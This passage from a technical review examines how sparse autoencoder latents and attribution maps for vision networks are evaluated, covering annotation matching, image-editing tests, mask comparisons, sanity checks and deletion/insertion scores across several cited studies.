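Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar gap without using annotations. Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and dataset, the SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. A language model described individual latents from captions of image patches, then used the descriptions to predict the latents' activations on other images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged below 0.45 in every combination.

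### The best of 16,384 latents

For each class, the ADE20K score uses only the best latent, and the best of many candidates scores well partly by luck. Suppose an unrelated latent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching a given score for a class, and that latents are independent. The chance that at least one unrelated latent reaches that score is 5% with 256 candidates and 96% with 16,384.

Beattie and colleagues limited the problem by choosing latents on ADE20K's training images and scoring them on its validation images. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a similar split, with 50 training images per class for choosing latents, and scores both the best single latent and the best five. Splitting the data removes matches that occur only by chance in the training images, but some coincidences hold in both sets. A latent for bathroom tiles will correlate with the label "toilet" in almost any collection of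 household photographs, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent.

K-means had as many candidates as the SAE and did worst, so a large pool isn't enough for a high score. But k-means is a poor control for pool size, because its clusters were probably tiny. On average, about 80% of the 16 patches that best fit a cluster shared a class, slightly more than for the plain SAE. But if k-means spreads "wall" over hundreds of clusters, no single cluster can contain more than a small part of the wall patches. A better control is an SAE of the same size with random weights.

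The score also depends on less than 1% of the dictionary, because at most 151 latents can be the best match for a class. The rest could be meaningless without affecting the score.

### Fish anatomy and the trouble with position

Beattie and colleagues repeated the test on FishVista, a collection of fish photographs. They trained SAEs on 56,300 images and scored them on 4,600 others with outlines of ten body parts. The Matryoshka SAE reached a mean average precision of 0.610, and nine of the ten parts had a latent scoring at least 0.3. Parts that cover few patches scored lower. Some of that difference may come from the metric, since its chance level is higher for parts that cover more of the patches.

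In another test on *Heliconius* butterflies, they ranked latents by how well each separated two similar-looking subspecies. The ranking needed only species labels and put latents for known diagnostic traits near the top.

A latent may also score high for "head" or "tail" because it responds to position in the image. Vision transformers such as DINOv3 encode the position of each patch, and the FishVista images are fairly alike. If most of the fish face left, a latent that responds to the left side of the picture will match "head" quite well. The outlines can't show whether such a latent responds to the head or to its position.

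*Sparse Groundings*, an ICML 2026 workshop benchmark covering six vision encoders and two sets of SAE latents, shows how serious this can be. Researchers commonly support claims about what an encoder represents by reading the patches that cover an object, so the benchmark adds two controls with the same number of patches. One uses the same locations in a blank image, which removes the content but keeps the coordinates. The other uses background patches from the original image to preserve the context without the object.

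In one test, a probe predicted which cell of a 7-by-7 grid contained the object. With SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.991, compared with 0.998 on the blank image. Each patch carries its own coordinates, so the choice of patches already revealed which cell contained the object. Balanced accuracy on the blank image was at least 0.978 for all eight representations, so a near-perfect result on this test is no evidence that an encoder represents where the object is.

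The background control showed that every encoder carried information about an object's identity and attributes in patches that did not contain the object. This complicates scores based on masks, because a latent for beds may also be active on the bedroom wall and lose points for it, while a latent for bedrooms in general gains points whenever its active patches include the bed. The problem was less severe on natural photographs with boxes around the objects, where five of the six encoders had more information in the object patches than in the strongest control. The exception was MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches.

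In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The SAE's latents predicted annotated textures, backgrounds, emotions and actions better than captions from two vision-language models did, and its patch maps lined up with segmentation masks. They then masked the area where a latent was active and measured how far CLIP's confidence in the image's class fell. The drop shows that CLIP uses something in that area, but not necessarily the named concept, because the mask hides everything else there too.

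### Attributes spread over several latents

CUB's annotations don't outline the birds' attributes in the photographs, so Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on one activation vector per image, from CLIP and from DINOv2. They then compared each latent's on-off pattern across the photographs with the annotators' answers.

The simplest method is one-to-one matching, which pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1 score. This is too strict because feature splitting can spread one attribute across several latents. Taking the three or five best latents doesn't help much, because they are often near-copies of one another. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) instead selects a small set of latents that complement each other.

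Take ten photographs, of which the first five show a striped belly, and three latents:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Latent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Latent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

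One-to-one matching picks B, which is also on for three birds with plain bellies. FBMP usually chooses by a score that gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{\beta} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

1. A has the highest F0.5, so it joins the team. The team's F1 is 0.75.
2. FBMP crosses off the striped birds that A has found. Photographs 4 and 5 remain.
3. It scores the latents against those two photographs only. C matches them exactly and scores 1, while B scores 0.29 because it is on for six other photographs.
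4. C joins, and the team counts as on whenever A *or* C is on. This reproduces the annotation, so F1 rises to 1.
5. No further latent can improve F1, and the procedure stops.

If FBMP had chosen by F1, it would have started with B, crossed off all five striped birds, and ended at 0.77. Precision matters more at the start because a later latent can add missing birds but can't remove wrong ones.

Joining latents with OR works when the SAE has split an attribute into cases, such as striped bellies on sparrows and striped bellies on woodpeckers. It doesn't work for Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which one latent represents stripes and another represents the belly, because identifying a striped belly then requires AND. (The formula for their final score has an AND, but their algorithm and their later test with edited images both use OR.) FBMP may therefore still underrate an SAE that builds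 attributes out of reusable parts such as "yellow" and "throat".

With a limit of three latents per attribute, FBMP did better than one-to-one matching for every type of SAE. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 for one SAE, half of CUB's 312 attributes still needed five latents or fewer. Adding the next-best latent by F1 worked poorly. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen that way had an adjusted score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for FBMP.

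### Correcting for dictionary size

The match score for an SAE is the average F1 over all attributes. Klotz and colleagues also computed it for SAEs with random weights, and it rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and both vision networks. These SAEs had learned nothing, so the score rose only because larger dictionaries offered more candidates. With the 1 in 5,000 chance assumed earlier, the probability that at least one unrelated latent passes rises from 2.5% at 128 latents to 56% at 4,096. Allowing teams of latents makes a chance match even more likely, since 4,096 latents can form more than eleven billion teams of three, although FBMP tries only a small part of them.

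The correction is to subtract the score of an untrained SAE under the same matching procedure:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}$$

This random baseline is stricter than a comparison with pure noise. A random latent in an untrained SAE is still computed from the activations of a trained network, and random directions in those activations can carry some information about birds. Similarly, Network Dissection still found some detectors in a rotated layer. But subtracting the baseline adjusts only the average, so it can't identify which attributes matched by chance.

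After the correction, larger dictionaries were not always better. On CUB with CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 256 latents. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch of images, peaked at 512. TopK SAEs, which keep the 32 strongest activations for each image, improved up to 2,048. All of them scored well below supervised probes on the same activations, so a lot of the attribute information in CLIP doesn't show up in single latents or small groups of latents.

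### Photographs that differ in one thing

In one COCO dictionary, the top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, one of them without a visible ball. A natural test is to remove the ball from a tennis photograph and measure the latent again, but collections of real photographs rarely contain pairs that differ only in whether the ball is present. Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions.

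Klotz and colleagues' synCUB dataset contains 2,933 pairs of bird photographs covering 43 attributes. The editor receives a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute. It then changes that attribute in the first photograph, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird's pose and the background. For synCOCO, the editor removes every instance of one kind of object from a crowded scene. Klotz and colleagues kept 2,534 of the 9,000 pairs made this way. They did not try adding objects because replacing a dining table with a car, for example, would look unrealistic.

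The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents follow the edit. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the latents matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $I_{\text{rem}}$ those matched to the attribute it removes. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is on for the original image and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same for the edited image. Then

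$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i$$

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average of $\delta$ over all pairs. The maximum works as an OR, so a team is on if any of its latents is. Suppose an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" team switches on, $\delta_{\text{add}}$ is 1, and if the "solid" team switches off, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −1, which gives the pair the best possible value of 2. On synCOCO nothing is added, so the best value is 1. A team that is on for nearly every bird scores about 0 because it doesn't switch, even if its F1 is respectable.

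### Where matching and editing disagree

Klotz and colleagues first tested whether their scores and three existing ones could distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. One of the existing scores, MS, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025).

| Score | What it measures | Trained compared with untrained SAEs |
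|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Agreement with annotations | Clearly higher on both datasets |
| TAPAScore | Response to edits | Clearly higher; untrained SAEs are near zero |
| FMS | How well latents predict attributes | Little difference on CUB, a difference on COCO |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference on either dataset |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar after encoding | Lower than for untrained SAEs |

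Random projections tend to preserve distances, which makes the CKNNA result less surprising. MS was designed to compare individual latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, so it may still work for its original purpose despite failing here.

Both new scores passed this check, but they can rank dictionary sizes differently. On CUB with CLIP, the match score of TopK SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger dictionaries fit the annotations better without encoding the attributes. This seems plausible, because a large dictionary has room for latents that track a species, and species predicts most attributes in unedited photographs. Alternatively, the latents may have become too narrow. A latent for spotted breasts on thrushes would match the labels in ordinary photographs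 but stay off when another species appears with spots in an edited image.

Across 24 combinations of SAE type and dictionary size on CLIP, match score and TAPAScore correlated positively on synCUB, most strongly for FBMP with F0.5. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. Choosing an SAE for COCO by its best single matches would therefore tend to favour one that responds less when the object disappears. Dictionary size probably explains most of this, because matching improved or levelled off in the larger dictionaries while the response to edits mostly declined.

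Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Their evidence is strongest for CLIP. With DINOv2, the decline at larger sizes was milder, and on synCUB, the Matryoshka SAEs responded best to edits when their dictionaries were largest.

### Side effects of editing

These comparisons assume that the edit changed only one attribute. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested earlier text-guided editing methods and found that they often changed unrelated attributes or much of the background, and that their results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. If adding spots to a bird's breast also darkens it, a latent that responds to dark breasts will appear to detect spots.

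Klotz and colleagues had a classifier flag suspicious edits and then inspected pairs by hand. On synCOCO they inspected every pair they kept. They rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object remained. On synCUB they inspected only flagged pairs, and they estimated the remaining error rate at about 10% from a blind recheck of unflagged pairs.

Klotz and colleagues also checked the latents matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. These switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which they consider low. The synCUB figure still seems high for edits meant to change one attribute, though the image editor may not be responsible for all of it. If the groups of latents for "yellow throat" and "yellow crown" share a latent for yellow, an edit to the throat can switch both. The check does make it less likely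 that the latents were reacting to general traces of editing, since such latents would switch for all kinds of edits and raise both figures.

Automatically checking where the pixels changed would help catch unwanted changes to the background. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes such a check for edits made with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A detector and a segmentation model outline the area that should change, and a pair of images passes only if colours and structure differ enough inside the outline and very little outside it. An edit that added spots to a breast and also darkened it would still pass, because both changes are inside the outline.

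Some concepts can't be edited cleanly. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images that differed in one latent's concept and had a multimodal language model describe the latent from them. On synthetic faces, where concepts are often things like glasses or hats, the pairs led to slightly better descriptions than randomly chosen contrasting images did (an F1 on new images of 67.2% against 65.9%). The pairs led to clearly worse descriptions on tissue slides (60.5% against 68.4%) and satellite images (65.2% against 69.6%). Meissen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the counterpart of an image of "open water" would be. TAPAScore has the same limit, so it suits spots and umbrellas much better than scene types or overall texture.

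### Latents that match no label

In most dictionaries, the great majority of latents match nothing in the annotations. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these latents capture low-level or background properties that matter to the network but aren't counted in their scores. The labels can also be wrong or too specific. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents apparently encoded the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", at least one of the top images was mislabelled, which counts against the SAE.

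One response is to do without labels. MS measures only how closely the images that activate a latent resemble one another, using a separate vision network. Pach and colleagues compared it with human judgement in 1,000 questions, each of which showed two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing. People agreed with MS 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two sets' scores were far apart. This is decent evidence that MS can be used to compare two latents. The paper's comparison of dictionaries is weaker, because it reports the highest MS in each one. In one layer of CLIP, the highest MS rose from 0.61 to 1.00 as the dictionary grew 64-fold, but some of that rise could again come from taking the maximum over more latents.

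Label-free scores also don't agree with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between MS and their own description-based score, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction or sparsity. Their score is supported by only a small human study, with 16 people and two latents. Chiaburu and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to base evaluation on ground truth.

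Annotations can also test a method that is later used without them. Meissen and colleagues started with directions for known facial attributes and had a language model describe them without access to the labels. The model then used each description to predict which new faces would activate the direction. The descriptions scored an F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true labels. This small gap gives some reason to trust the method's descriptions of unlabeled latents, at least for faces.

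*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels in training instead. Some of the SAE's features learn to predict whether and where given concepts appear, and "free" features learn whatever the labels don't cover. Because the SAE has trained on the labels, its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence. The labels also come from a segmentation model and a vision-language model, not from people.

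Researchers can test a latent's usefulness without labels by changing its activation. Pach and colleagues did this in the CLIP encoder that supplies images to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. They set one latent to a chosen value at every patch, which made LLaVA's answers include or omit that latent's concept without any change to the language model. TAPAScore can't provide this evidence because it edits the image and measures only the latent's response. Steering is also limited, because a value high enough to change the answer may be far outside the range that ordinary photographs produce.

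## Comparing attribution maps with object and lesion masks

Researchers usually compare an attribution map with the annotated outline of whatever the network predicted, such as the bird in a photograph or the tumour in a scan. The comparison takes little effort, but a correct map can fail it if the network relied on something outside the outline, as in the baseball-bat example.

### How a map is made

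The simplest map is a gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class, the value at pixel $i$ is $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, where each channel $k$ has its own coarse activation map $F^k$ with $H \times W$ positions. It averages the gradient of the class score over those positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted activation maps and removes negative values:

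$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial S}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}, \qquad E = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k F^k\Big)$$

Each channel adds to the map wherever it is active, in proportion to the average effect of its activations on the class score. The map is often a grid of 14 by 14 or smaller, so researchers have to enlarge it to lay it over the image.

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Each value comes from an actual intervention on the input, but the method needs a separate run of the network for every patch, and the map is blocky.

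### Three localization scores

Let $E_i \ge 0$ be the map's value at pixel $i$, and let $M$ be the set of pixels inside the mask. The pointing game checks whether the highest value falls inside the mask, and reports the share of $N$ images on which it does:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_i E_i^{(n)} \in M^{(n)}\big]$$

Medical researchers often call this the hit rate. Thresholded IoU turns the map into a region by keeping the pixels above some value $\tau$, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the mask:

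$$\mathrm{IoU}_\tau = \frac{|\{i: E_i \ge \tau\} \cap M|}{|\{i: E_i \ge \tau\} \cup M|}, \qquad \mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

The choice of score can reverse a ranking of attribution methods. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani et al., 2026) compares a new variant of Grad-CAM with eight existing ones on Pascal VOC photographs, where the annotated boxes cover 44% of the image on average. The new variant produces concentrated maps, which had the best pointing-game score (94.7%) but a mean IoU of only 26.1%. Grad-CAM++, whose maps are broader, scored 88.2% on the pointing game and 42.8% on IoU.

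Object size also affects what counts as a good relevance mass. A uniform map has a relevance mass equal to the mask's share of the image, so a score of 0.10 is no better than chance for an object that covers a tenth of the image, but good for a tumour that covers a hundredth. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide relevance mass by that share and call the result lift, which is 1 for a uniform map.

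### A bird, some water and an outline

A made-up example shows what raises these scores. A photograph of a waterbird is divided into 100 cells. The bird covers 10 cells, and the water behind it covers 40. Two classifiers identify the species correctly. One, the bird classifier, relies on the six cells that show the head and breast, and slightly on ten cells of water. The other, the water classifier, relies on 20 cells of water and does not use the bird cells.

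A faithful map for the bird classifier has the value 1 on six of the ten bird cells and 0.2 on ten water cells. Its values sum to 8, with 6 on the bird, so its relevance mass is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, only the six bird cells remain, and the IoU with the bird mask is 6/10. A faithful map for the water classifier has the value 1 on its 20 water cells and 0 elsewhere. A third map has the value 1 on all ten bird cells, regardless of which classifier it is meant to explain.

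| Classifier | Map | Pointing game | IoU | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the bird | Faithful | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Uses the bird | Outline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the water | Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the water | Outline | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outline gets a perfect score for the water classifier, even though it contains no information about that classifier, and the faithful map gets zero. Even for the bird classifier, the outline does better than the faithful map on two of the three scores, because the faithful map leaves out the parts of the bird that the classifier doesn't use.

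The same thing probably happens with real birds. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad ran nine attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and compared the maps with object masks. On CUB, Grad-CAM++ had an IoU of 0.72 and occlusion only 0.48, although occlusion is the method that directly measures the effect of removing part of the image. They point out that attribution maps mark the parts that decide the class, such as a beak or belly, so incomplete coverage of the object is expected. A low IoU is a problem for someone who wants to use the map as a segmentation, but it is weak evidence that the map misdescribes the classifier.

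### A test that the outline would fail

An obvious defect of the outline is that it would stay the same if someone replaced the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps share this defect. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal as the learned weights disappear.

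Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for the trained network as for a fully random one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the bird in the test image was still recognizable after several blocks of layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the input can dominate the product.

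This result was influential because researchers had often judged maps by eye, and a map that traces the edges of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes depends on the data. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. Its failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly because the main object in them tends to have the strongest edges and also to determine the label.

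A map that changes with the weights can still be wrong, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Failing is more informative, and methods that fail can still score well against masks. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that LayerCAM had the highest pointing-game score of the eight existing methods (30.7%, versus 19.9% for Grad-CAM). Its maps were also largely insensitive to the classifier's weights, so it seems to be a partial real-world example of the bird outline.

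### Maps compared with radiologists

Researchers built CheXlocalize, a dataset of chest X-rays with outlined findings, to measure how well attribution maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others independently outlined the same findings on the 668 test X-rays to provide a human benchmark. The researchers then compared seven attribution methods with the first pair's outlines. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24% lower and its hit rate 29% lower than the benchmark radiologists'.

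The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the benchmark, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Low resolution may be part of the reason, because Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The benchmark radiologists also agreed imperfectly with the first pair. Their highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, and Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than they did on two of the ten findings.

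These figures cover only X-rays that had both a mask and a map for the finding, so that the network's wrong diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) later used the same masks but included false positives and false negatives in its IoU, so the two studies' IoU figures are not directly comparable.

The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is the hardest to interpret. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, meaning a 96.9% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a device above a random one without. Yet the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something that tends to accompany devices, which the map correctly highlighted, or it may have used the devices themselves and Grad-CAM put the peak in the wrong place. The CheXlocalize researchers acknowledged that their data couldn't show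 whether the network, the map or both were at fault. Kim and colleagues object to mask comparisons for the same reason, and *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the same objection to any ground truth taken from a dataset.

### One method, very different scores

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that mask comparisons primarily measure the quality of the model, not of the attribution method. To demonstrate this, they kept the method fixed and changed the network. They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it on CheXlocalize with an extra term in the loss:

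$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\|E(x) - M(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $E(x)$ is the attribution map scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' mask. Minimizing the extra term concentrates attribution inside the mask. The researchers used the inverted mask for a second version of the network, which has the opposite effect. They scored all versions with Grad-CAM on X-rays outside the fine-tuning set.

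| Finding | Network | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened central chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For a widened central chest, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.93 on one network and 0.00 on another with the same AUC. A test on only one of these networks could therefore make Grad-CAM look excellent or useless, depending on which was chosen.

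The experiment is convincing about the score, but the table can't show whether the networks changed which parts of the X-ray they rely on. The extra loss term acts on the map, so a network might satisfy it by changing its gradients while still relying on the same parts of the image. The moved map would then be unfaithful, and Grad-CAM would be partly to blame after all.

The effect was also smaller in the paper's main experiment, which covered three architectures and four attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM. Baniecki and colleagues measured rank accuracy, the fraction of a map's top k pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. The difference in rank accuracy between pushing maps into the mask and pushing them out of it reached 0.24 for one combination of architecture and method. It was below 0.1 for most combinations and close to zero for Layer-wise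 Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

### When a mask can still be useful

Masks are more informative if an experimenter has already shown what the model relies on, without using an attribution map. Suppose covering the bird ruins a classifier's prediction and covering the background barely affects it. The classifier must then be using something inside the mask, so a map that puts most of its weight on the water is wrong, and the mask score tests the attribution method. The bird classifier from the example would pass this check, but the water classifier would not.

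The outline would still not be a good explanation. A mask can't be used to tell a map of the head from a map of the feet, so IoU would still be higher for maps that fill the whole bird. The pointing game is fairer here because it gives the outline and the faithful map of the head and breast the same score.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, combine masks with interventions more directly. For networks that segment images, they define the output as the average probability of the target class inside its mask. They take the 20% of pixels inside the mask that rank highest in the attribution map, replace them with an average value, and measure how far this probability falls. They then do the same with the top 20% of pixels outside the mask. A large fall in the first test means that the highlighted part of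 the object matters, while a large change in the second means that the network depends on the object's surroundings, which comparing the map with the mask alone would not reveal.

Sakib and colleagues tested four methods. The one that covers regions of a grid, much as occlusion does, had the largest effect inside the mask and the smallest outside. But this method has an advantage, because it builds its map by recording how much covering regions lowers the same probability that the benchmark later measures.

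### Deletion, insertion and the choice of filler

Deletion and insertion tests drop the mask altogether. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the parts of the image in the order that the map ranks them, most important first, and records the predicted probability as the removed share $s$ grows from 0 to 1. The score is the area under that curve:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(s)\,ds$$

A low area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so a high area is good. The bird outline would score badly on the water classifier in both tests, since removing the bird would not change that classifier's predicted probability.

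The difficulty is that "removing" part of an image means putting something else there. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tests how much the replacement matters. The study used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, and removed patches in four ways. Three fill the patch with a fixed intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch, so no artificial pixels enter the computation. The table shows the deletion scores for three attribution methods and for a random order.

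| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| The scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order does about as well as any of the methods, and slightly better than HiResCAM. With attention masking, all three methods do clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation with black patches to strong artifacts. The black they used was far darker than anything in the test scans, and the network's confidence probably collapsed because the image looked so strange, whichever patches were missing.

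They also emphasize that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks but have overlapping confidence intervals. The results also come from a single network, with an accuracy of only 57% on three classes. Still, the comparison with a random order shows that a deletion score alone means little. Attention masking isn't a general solution, because it requires a transformer.

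Sakib and colleagues found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and that the method with the best insertion scores did not have the best deletion scores. They therefore do not rank methods by insertion alone.

### Better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on the same networks. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one version normally and another with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which adds a penalty that is low when flipping or cropping a scan flips or crops its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The penalty doesn't use the radiologists' outlines of the tumours, so the outlines remain an independent check.

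The evaluation included insertion, deletion and a region-removal test, which divides the scan into 70 regions and removes them in order of their average map value. All figures are averages over five splits of the patients.

| Measure | Better if | Normal training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
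| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores improved by more than the typical variation between splits, which was about four percentage points for the pointing game. Among the other tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same, but the changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between splits. Akter and colleagues conclude that a map can match the tumour's location more closely without explaining the classifier more faithfully.

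That is a fair reading, although finding no evidence of a gain in faithfulness doesn't show that there was none. Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how confident a network is on damaged images, which may differ between the two versions for reasons unrelated to their maps. The study used one attribution method, one architecture, one dataset and one random seed, so another training run could give somewhat different numbers.

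In its most striking result, both networks identified pituitary tumours with an accuracy above 94%, but the peak of the map lay inside the tumour on only 7% of slices with normal training and 13% with CGC. The networks may have used a shortcut. Earlier work on this dataset had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from other information, including anatomy and the choice of slice, and pituitary tumours always grow in the same place.

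But Akter and colleagues took their maps from the last stage of the network, so low resolution could account for much of their result. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to their network's last layer, an 8-by-8 grid, using another collection of brain scans. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, less than one cell of that grid, and Grad-CAM's peak lay inside the tumour on 1.3% of those scans. With their own method, adding a 30-by-30 layer to the map raised the figure from 7% to 28% without any change to the classifier.

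Their deletion and insertion scores don't establish whether the network depended on the highlighted areas outside the tumour. With normal training, the deletion score for pituitary tumours was 0.07, by far the best of the three tumour types, which would suggest that it did. However, the insertion score was 0.43, by far the worst. A simpler explanation for both scores is that the network rarely predicts "pituitary" when much of a scan is missing, whichever part it is. Removing regions in a random order, as Poolpol and colleagues did, would help to test this. Covering only the tumour would test more directly whether the network relies on it, provided that the filler doesn't itself change the prediction.

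## Models trained on images with a known cue

An experimenter can make a network rely on an annotated cue, such as a watermark, by choosing training images and labels so that the network needs the cue to be accurate. After training, the experimenter checks that the network uses the cue. If it appears to, a saliency map that misses the cue is probably wrong. The strength of the evidence that the network uses the cue depends on the check.

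### The same images with two sets of labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination, so the object gives no information about the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog should therefore matter to one network and be clutter to the other. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing each part of the image:

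| Network | Accuracy on full images | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

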